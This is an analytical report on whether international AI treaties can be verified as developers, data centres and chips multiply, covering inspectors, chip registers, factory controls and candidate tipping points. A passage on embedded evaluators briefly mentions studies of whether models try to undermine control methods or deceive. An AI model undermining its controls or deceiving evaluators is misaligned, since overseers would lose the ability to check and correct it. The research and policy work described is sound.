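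The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a treaty can work with many parties and many facilities. Ordinary chemical plants can make some weapons ingredients, much as an ordinary AI data centre can train a dangerous model. Inspectors normally make around 240 visits a year to industrial sites, about one for every twenty sites. Members must declare what they hold, pass national laws that bind their own companies, and limit trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

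The number of parties is also somewhat misleading. The United States and Russia held about 94% of the declared stocks, and Washington and Moscow had already signed an agreement in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their weapons. That agreement never took effect, but it made the wider treaty easier to conclude. Negotiating with everyone else still took years, as one would expect from Oye's argument about bargaining costs.

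These three cases don't settle the third premise, because all of them are treaties that states managed to conclude, and a fair test would include failed attempts. Even so, the treaty with the fewest parties took the least time to negotiate and was the only one to collapse.

The chemical treaty has remained in force despite serious violations. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later blamed its forces for attacks with sarin and chlorine. Britain blamed Russia for using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. If each of the 193 parties had a 5% chance of cheating undetected, at least one would almost certainly be doing so. The treaty has still been worth having, because one hidden stockpile could do far less damage than the destroyed ones could have done. An AI treaty could also be worth having despite cheating if a single secret training run did limited harm. If one run could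 cause a global catastrophe, even the 10% chance of undetected cheating in a two-party treaty would be too high.

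## What monitoring requires as developers, sites and chips multiply

Treaty members can reduce the chance of a secret training run by monitoring each other more closely, but that takes people and equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inspections of AI developers, data centres and chip factories. A new developer needs a team of evaluators, a new data centre needs inspectors, and new chips need entries in a register. There are so few chip factories that their number hardly affects the workload.

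### What three proposals would monitor

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about that size. Inspectors would check that developers trained their declared models as they said, and that those models meet the agreed rules. They would also have to establish that nobody is using large amounts of compute without declaring it. This would involve every large collection of chips in the world, not just the chips of one developer that has declared a run.

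Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of verification:

- security features inside the chips that record what the chips do
- devices that read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all of it
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
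- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so using several would give some protection if one failed. States could start soon with the three that rely on people. The other three still need a lot of research, and the resulting equipment would have to go into every chip or data centre that the treaty covers.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology. Harack and colleagues rate an agreement to pool AI resources as verifiable today, and one that regulates computation in data centres as verifiable only after five years of serious effort. They expect that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons will probably remain very hard to verify. They also find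 that research and policy changes now would make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a threat to national security.

These findings are based on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a treaty would have to cover small sites too. Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute produces much more capable models. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Future treaties may have to regulate even that work. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. The proposed scheme puts special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and adds a shared data centre, checked by both sides, that analyses sensitive records without revealing them. The cost of the monitoring hardware would grow with the number of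 sites, while the cost of the shared data centre would grow much more slowly.

The strictest of the three proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone building AI far smarter than people until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any existing model. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing.

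The draft also requires states to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a cluster of that size could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues believe their scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, which seems to contradict the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. The two groups differ mostly in how much intrusion they think states would accept. Scher and colleagues' draft makes up for missing technology by putting inspectors on site and switching off any chips whose use they can't verify. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would also protect military and commercial secrets, and nobody has yet built the hardware for those methods.

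### How a lower threshold enlarges the task

The table shows how much more a treaty would have to monitor as its threshold falls. The model counts come from Epoch AI, except the one for 10^24 FLOP, which comes from Scher and colleagues. The last two columns assume that H100s run at 40% of peak speed. The last column also uses the figure of 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

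| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it by mid-2025 | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Runs of this size that the world's chips could in principle do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 or 3 | 29,000 | 550 |
| 10^25 | 33 | 2,900 | 5,500 |
| 10^24 | 50 to 100 | 290 | 55,000 |
| 10^23 | at least 324 | 29 | 550,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP increases the number of known models above it about tenfold. But a run at the lower threshold needs only a hundredth as many chips, so the number of places where a run could happen may grow much faster than the number of models. The figure of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP is probably low, since the counts at 10^23 and 10^25 suggest at least 100.

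Counts of released models also understate the work of monitoring, because the draft treaty covers training runs of every kind, including experiments that never lead to a product. One H100 would need about 290 days to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, so the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2025 could complete about 3,000 such runs a day. The real number would be far smaller, because OpenAI uses much of that compute for larger runs and the treaty would ban much of the research behind them. But if even 1% of those runs went ahead, two inspectors would have to review the code and data for 30 runs a day at one company.

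The limit on clusters has a similar effect. The world's 16 million H100-equivalents could in principle form a million clusters of 16, but nearly half of them are in about a hundred large data centres. Nobody knows how the rest are divided. If the other 8 million or so were in clusters averaging 1,000 H100-equivalents, there would be about 8,000 such clusters, and if the average were 100, there would be about 80,000.

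Even a fixed limit would cover more machines as chips improve. Seven of Nvidia's B200s already exceed 16 H100-equivalents, so a single server with eight would have to be in a monitored facility. Better algorithms would also force the limit down. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a limit of 16 would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on better training methods mainly to prevent this.

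### Evaluators inside the developers

Independent evaluators already work inside two frontier developers, at the companies' invitation. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. Six people from the evaluation company Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine the methods used to control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

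The twelve developers with models above 10^25 FLOP would need 72 evaluators at six people per developer. Scher and colleagues want auditors from both the United States and China in selected high-risk organisations. If each country sent six people to all twelve developers, the total would be 144.

A lower threshold would require many more auditors. Those twelve developers had trained 33 models, an average of just under three each. At that average, the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP would come from about 120 developers, and placing twelve auditors with each would take more than 1,400 people. That figure is too high, because a company with thirty employees would not need twelve auditors, but even two per developer would take 240.

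Finding evaluators may be harder than paying them. Anthropic says they need expertise in frontier models, should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Few organisations seem to meet those conditions. METR, for example, is also one of the four assessors OpenAI names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

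The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to a public inspectorate for frontier models. The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff in July 2026, days before it gained the power to demand access to models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe put the whole Office at 140 staff. The evaluation unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

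Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 77 models above the EU threshold at the end of 2026 and 165 at the end of 2028. With 36 staff, the unit would go from about two models per person to between four and five. It would have to fill all 40 new posts to stay at about two. The real workload would be lighter, because companies retire old models and don't sell every model in Europe. Even so, the policy group Pour Demain thought the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

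Adding evaluators would help less if companies could still decide what the evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had seen that evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take those conclusions partly on trust, which a rival government probably wouldn't do.

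### Inspectors at the data centres

Large data centres are few enough for inspectors to watch all of them. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Placing two at each of the 99 data centres on Epoch's list would require about 200 inspectors, or 400 if the United States and China each sent a pair. They would cover nearly half of the world's AI compute.

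The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 facilities. It needs fewer staff because it uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or a piece of equipment. A similar mix could work for large data centres, although a camera can't show what a chip is computing.

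The 8,000 or more clusters that might hold the rest of the compute would be much harder to monitor. Chemical weapons inspectors spot-check about one site in twenty each year, which would be far too infrequent for AI because 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Their draft therefore requires continuous monitoring through some mix of inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

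Small clusters would also take longer to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues expect authorities could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They would start with the largest sites, which could also reach the ceiling fastest.

| Clusters larger than | When authorities should have them under monitoring | Time a cluster of this size needs for 10^24 FLOP |
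|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | About 1 day |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Two years | Two years |

Most chips would be under monitoring within days because they are concentrated in large clusters, but most clusters would take longer. The timetable is still optimistic. The treaty's text gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, while this schedule, from an appendix, allows two years to find the smallest.

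A treaty can also reduce the number of sites. The draft would move clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger monitored facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If every site held at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, the world's 16 million would occupy at most 1,600 sites, a little over twice the number of facilities the IAEA monitors. States might first have to build more data centres to hold the chips. Universities, hospitals and armies might object to giving up physical control of their machines, though the draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

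For undeclared sites, the draft relies on intelligence, whistleblowers and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. A state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Twenty inspections a year would be enough to follow up specific suspicions, but not to search a country with thousands of small clusters.

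### A register of chips

MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report on verification recommends that states mainly track chips rather than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI. Under the draft treaty, each state would register the location, type and number of chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. States would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

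A register of this size is not unusual, and it would grow more slowly than the world's compute because each new chip does more work than the old ones. The main expense is checking that the entries are accurate and complete. A register that covered 99% of the 16 million H100-equivalents would still leave out 160,000. In suitable clusters, those could carry out five runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or about 550 runs of 10^24, so a lower ceiling on training compute would require a more complete register.

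Chips that report their location would make the register much easier to check. A chip can exchange signals with several servers, and the delays show roughly where on Earth it is. Chipmakers could build this in, so checking each additional chip would take little extra work. But MIRI says current chips are not secure enough for a treaty to depend on this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good tamper-resistant mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and think fitting them to existing chips could take another year or two. Until then, inspectors would have to check chips in person.

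### Control at the factory

However many buyers there are, almost all advanced AI chips come from the same few suppliers, above all TSMC in Taiwan. This is a strong reason to doubt that growing numbers of developers and data centres will make monitoring impossible. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips rely on one generation of TSMC's manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

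Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a registered cluster. If the number of buyers rose from a hundred to a thousand, inspectors would have more deliveries to follow but the same factories to watch, and they would know how many chips to expect. States would have to stop production at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. They could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, which would limit the growth of every later monitoring task. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty.

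One precedent for monitoring is a 1987 arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which banned most of their medium-range missiles and let each side inspect the other's former missile factories for 13 years. Inspectors could watch the gates around the clock and weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. It is harder to tell from the outside what a chip does, but current AI chips are easier to recognise because they have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

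Factory controls do not cover chips that companies already own. If the world's compute kept growing threefold a year, those chips would make up only about a ninth of the total after two years. But they could still do the same training runs, so Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share. They also note that AI chips usually last only a few years, so the problem would shrink over time if states tracked every new chip. But factory records do not show where the chips already smuggled into China are now.

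Factory control also depends on two governments in particular. Most of the key plants are in Taiwan, which China claims and most states don't recognise. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan, though not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

China would have to open its own chip factories to monitoring too. Huawei's output is too small to matter much at the frontier, but it would matter a great deal if a treaty set a low limit on training compute. About 385 of its 910C chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 100 days if they ran as efficiently as H100s, and by the end of March Huawei had sold enough of them for more than 2,000 such runs at once.

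## Which counts analysts treat as tipping points

A tipping point would have to be an abrupt or irreversible change. Monitoring gets harder as developers, sites and chips multiply, but mostly gradually, and a treaty that costs a little more to enforce each year may still be worth having. No analyst appears to have named a number of developers or states at which an agreement becomes impossible. Several have described other conditions that might end the chance of an agreement, most of which have little to do with the number of actors.

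### How a steady trend can end an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the most exact tipping point, the date when an agreement to pause AI development stops holding. In its scenario, two countries agree to stop improving their AI, and each pays to monitor the other. One is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader time to find out and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. By month 24, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. With less time to respond, each country needs more monitoring to deter cheating, and the agreement fails once that monitoring costs a country more than it gains from cooperating.

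In Gan's example this happens at month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below 6.89 months. A cost that has been rising all along overtakes the benefit that month, without any sudden change in the chips. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries would need nearly 14 months to respond and would have only 12, so the agreement could never start. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pause for five years, longer than the agreement could last in any of these cases. These figures depend on assumed values for each country's gains and the cost of monitoring, which nobody has measured, so the mechanism is more useful than the dates.

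### Changes that nobody can undo

Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI and grades how reversible each one is. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. All five in the last group involve knowledge or software: better training methods, new kinds of AI that need less compute, and the training, release or independent spread of a dangerous model. He rates the spread of AI development to more states as difficult to reverse, and a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible.

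The table lists five candidate tipping points. The last column gives Barnett's grade for the closest item on his list, except in the first row, which he doesn't grade.

| Candidate | Possible measure | Late 2026 | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More covered models than a regulator can examine | Models above the EU threshold per evaluator | About two, by forecast | Easy |
| A third state at the frontier | Developers outside the United States and China within a factor of ten of the largest run | None known | Difficult |
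| Chinese chip supply that doesn't depend on imports | Huawei's yearly output as a share of Nvidia's | About 4% | Difficult |
| Dangerous training on unregistered clusters | Compute needed, compared with what 16 H100s can do in a year | GPT-4's abilities are roughly within reach | Almost impossible |
| Open models level with the best closed ones | Months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About four early in the year | Almost impossible |

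### More models than a regulator can examine

Epoch AI expected a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to become difficult to operate within a few years, because more than 200 models would exceed it by 2030. Kumar and Manning warn that regulators who underestimate how many models will exceed a threshold may not build enough capacity in time.

If the EU's 36 evaluators work in teams of six and each team needs two months per model, they can examine 36 models a year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies 32 new models above the EU threshold in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The breaking point would come in 2027, when the evaluators would start to fall behind, and their backlog would reach 16 models by the end of 2028. The two months is a guess, and a different guess would move the date.

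But the EU could stop the backlog from growing by hiring 12 more people or raising its threshold. An overloaded regulator is a budget problem that could make a treaty work badly for a few years, but it seems unlikely to make one impossible.

### A third state at the frontier

The United States and China lead in AI and are the two dominant powers, so Barnett thinks a deal between them could work, with each bringing in its allies. He expects such a deal to be harder if more states can develop advanced AI or if fewer of them side clearly with either power.

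No third state is close to matching the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes China as the next closest state to the United States, about seven months behind. The largest model on Epoch's list from the French company Mistral took about 1/24 as much compute as Grok 4. Europe's planned gigafactories would narrow the gap less than their size suggests. One with 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's B200 could complete about 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 30 times as much. All five sites working on a single run could complete about a sixth of that 2027 total, but they would have to work across several countries and turn away their other users for more than three months.

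A deal would become harder, but not necessarily impossible, if a third state reached the frontier. If each party has a 5% chance of cheating undetected, going from two parties to three raises the chance that at least one does from 10% to 14%. The difficulty would increase much more if the newcomer refused to join, because the United States and China would then be holding back while a rival caught up. For now, the United States could slow most newcomers because they depend on American chips.

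### Chinese chips without imports

Barnett calls the small number of chip suppliers an asset that governments should protect. If more countries could make advanced chips, inspectors would have to watch more factories and would have a less reliable figure for the total number of chips to check their registers against. If China were one of those countries, the United States would also lose leverage, because threatening to withhold chips would have little effect.

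How close a treaty is to needing China's consent depends on how much compute it would allow. Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, but it has already sold enough chips for many training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A treaty that caps training runs at or below that level therefore already needs China's consent, whatever happens to export controls.

The threat to withhold chips may also be weaker than Huawei's output suggests. Beijing has held back large-scale imports of H200s that Washington would allow, so refusing to sell it chips would put less pressure on it.

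Barnett thinks governments can keep the supply chain concentrated more easily than they can find chips that companies have already sold. A way of making advanced chips without huge factories would change that, but he considers it unlikely soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

### Dangerous training on unregistered clusters

Barnett says that controls on compute will probably become infeasible at some point if training keeps getting more efficient. He gives the example of a single consumer graphics card being able to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A treaty would have trouble well before then, once clusters too small to require registration could train such a model.

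The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. On their assumptions, a cluster of that size can complete about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The table shows when a hypothetical dangerous ability that first took 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 would come within reach of one such cluster, and of ten linked with no loss of efficiency. The rates span published estimates of how fast the required compute falls.

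| Yearly fall in compute needed | One cluster of 16 | Ten linked clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 2032 | 2029 |
| 3-fold | 2030 | 2028 |
| 10-fold | 2028 | 2027 |
| 60-fold | 2027 | 2026 |

These dates depend on the starting point, and analysts don't agree on which ability is dangerous or how much compute it first took. If it took 10^27 FLOP, the threefold row would move back by about two years. At threefold a year, a cluster of 16 H100s could train a match for GPT-4 in about seven months today, less than four years after GPT-4's release. Few people would call GPT-4 catastrophically dangerous, so this hasn't yet undermined a treaty, but later models will also become trainable on small clusters.

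The ten linked clusters are a real possibility, because both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on training across separate sites. Barnett suggests several responses, such as limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. He concedes that a skilled adversary might get around the traffic checks.

The point at which the compute needed for a training run drops below what inspectors can find comes closest to a true tipping point. The compute needed falls smoothly, but once it passes that threshold, many small clusters become relevant at about the same time. Nobody can withdraw a training method once it is public.

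### Open models level with closed ones

Nobody can recall published weights, but analysts usually track something else, which is how far open models trail closed ones on average.

Parity between open and closed models matters less than it sounds, because the irreversible event is the release of one particular open model, which could happen while open models still lag on average. With a gap of four months, as in early 2026, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model would probably be in an open one four months later, unless the developer held it back. Parity would deprive governments of those four months of warning.

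Barnett puts the decisive moment earlier still, when a company finishes training such a model. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that a company has deleted them all. Governments would then have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, and use is much harder to monitor because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

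Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that can substantially help to build a more dangerous one. In August 2026, he treated existing models as falling short of this definition. A month later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was becoming more able to build the next generation. If Amodei is right, the leading companies may already have models that meet Barnett's definition, or will soon, and counting developers would not have revealed this.

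### The case that time is running out

Barnett's argument for acting soon doesn't depend on knowing where any of these tipping points is. He says there are no clear "points of no return", and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. Most AI chips are in the United States, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Some governments might stockpile chips if they expect a ban, so the prospect of a treaty could make chips harder to track.

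He therefore recommends steps that would keep the option open with relatively little burden now and would not stop anyone from training a model today. Chipmakers would build location tracking into new chips, small buyers would rent computing power instead of owning it, and governments would keep chipmaking equipment away from states unlikely to accept verification.

That is a good reason to take precautions that are easy to take, but it is weaker support for the claim that the chance of a treaty is about to disappear, because a tipping point that nobody can see could be many years away or already past. MIRI itself wrote in March 2026 that effective verification still seemed possible.

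*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic about the number of actors. It counts AI companies, universities, states and open-source communities, calls the total "large and growing", and concludes that coordination is harder than it was for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but it gives no threshold. Most of these actors could not train a frontier model, so the count overstates how many a treaty would have to restrain. It would become more relevant if small clusters were enough to train dangerous models.

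### The case that the important numbers haven't grown

In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that only one Chinese company was at or near the frontier. Several more have since become serious competitors, but a treaty would still need the same two governments, the US and China. Gan points out that a pause between them would involve a large shared stake and few players, both of which make cooperation easier.

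A narrow treaty could keep the number of parties low. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an agreement covering all AI would be infeasible. It proposes limiting only the projects working on the most advanced general-purpose systems, and leaving technologies such as military drones and automated cyberweapons to separate agreements.

But two rivals can find it harder to agree even if nobody joins them. Gan also considers a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That is more than his example countries would accept, so they would never reach an agreement. If this is right, China's share of the world's compute, which is still low at about 10%, is a better warning sign than the number of states with frontier developers.

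Rising costs may also be reducing the number of developers that matter. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies setting the pace, and on current trends they could control most of the world's AI compute within about five years. In Epoch's conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep spending at the frontier. The scenario assumed that disappointing results would put investors off. That hasn't happened, but very high costs could have a similar effect.

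Having fewer leading developers would help a treaty that slowed the largest training runs, since inspectors could put most of their effort into two companies. It would help much less with a treaty that set a fixed ceiling on the size of runs, because other developers would keep crossing that ceiling. Both companies are American, so consolidation would simplify the US government's job without changing what it has to settle with China. But consolidation might also make that job harder, since Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they grow richer and more powerful.

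### The case that political will decides

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* blamed competitive pressure, which discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and a lack of tools for slowing down together. They didn't mention the number of developers. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. *The Manhattan Trap* goes further, arguing that controlling the development of superintelligence is in each state's own strategic interest because a race would be so damaging.

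Recent events mostly support this reading. The number of frontier states barely changed in the second half of 2026, but the politics shifted both for and against a treaty. Trump attacked the proposal for an international institution, but the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A change of position by the US or Chinese government would help a treaty more than halving the number of developers would.

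Barnett's grades fit this too, since he considers a refusal to accept inspections reversible. Governments that changed their minds in 2030 could still sign a treaty, but they couldn't recall a model published in 2028. Whether governments reach an agreement depends on political will, but the technical trends in the meantime determine how much it could still achieve.

### What Amodei infers from the number of actors

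In 2026, Amodei published two essays on slowing AI. The September essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He proposed the third step only "to the extent this is possible" and stressed that verification would be difficult. He wanted companies to spend more time on safety without halting training.

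In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that in a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, but he gives no figure. The reasoning seems to be that if many companies can build it, one company's refusal won't prevent it, so a careful company does more good by taking part and showing the others how. Anthropic's founders based the company on this idea, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says, for instance, that other companies become more interested in a safety practice once a few job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it.

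The large number of actors supports only part of this argument. It is a reason to doubt that abstaining would stop AI, but it doesn't make careful building more effective. If anything, one company's care matters less when many others are building too, unless they copy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that copying would be enough. He considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so in his view companies that all met them would still be racing towards superintelligence. Amodei also has a commercial interest in concluding that a careful company should keep building.

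Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in the same essay, but he doesn't base this on the number of actors. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason has much to do with feasibility, and it is about one rival state.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same situation. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

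Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the research will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he expects a deal with China to be necessary. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. A seven-month lead might therefore cover one extra year, but probably not two. Domestic measures alone may not provide even one extra year. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. So even on Amodei's estimate of the time needed, coordination with China may matter more than he suggests in his essays.

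### Forecasting questions

Forecasting sites could in principle show whether people expect any of these tipping points. In February 2024 Metaculus (2024), a site that combines many people's predictions, asked whether the US government would conclude before 2026 that someone had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. The 32 forecasters gave this a 90% chance. On 20 January 2025, Metaculus annulled the question, so no forecast counted as right or wrong. It gave no reason on the question's page, but on the same day President Trump revoked the order requiring companies to report such models.

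xAI released Grok-3 a month later, so the forecasters were probably right that a developer would pass the threshold in time. But the question was whether the government would find that a developer had passed it, and the government had lost its main way of determining that.

Naming a second source in case the first disappeared would have been safer, but a source can also remain available and go out of date. A question about how many models had passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 might have used Epoch's public list. That list has barely changed since mid-2025, so the answer would be two, although the true number is probably above ten. A good question on these counts has to specify who decides the answer, what happens if they stop publishing, and whether to include a new version of an old model.

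Metaculus also asked how far apart the largest models from authoritarian and non-authoritarian countries would be in 2030, measured in FLOP. The median answer of 24 forecasters was 2.6 × 10^25, with a range of 5.4 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^26. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 4 had already exceeded the largest known Chinese model by about 4.6 × 10^26 in July 2025. The difference in FLOP is also a poor measure, because it would grow tenfold if both sides trained models ten times larger, even though the ratio between them would stay the same.

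Another forecasting question was when a Chinese organisation would train a large model on chips at least one and a half times as fast as an H100. Only eight forecasters answered, and their median date was February 2025. The question doesn't reliably measure China's chip supply, because the chips can be made by anyone and located anywhere. A Chinese company renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia could meet the criteria, which would show continued dependence on foreign chips.

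None of these questions is about how many developers or states will be able to train a frontier model. A question on that subject would be more reliable if it did not depend on compute figures, which companies increasingly keep secret. One example is whether a developer based outside the United States and China will come within a set number of points of the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by a given date.
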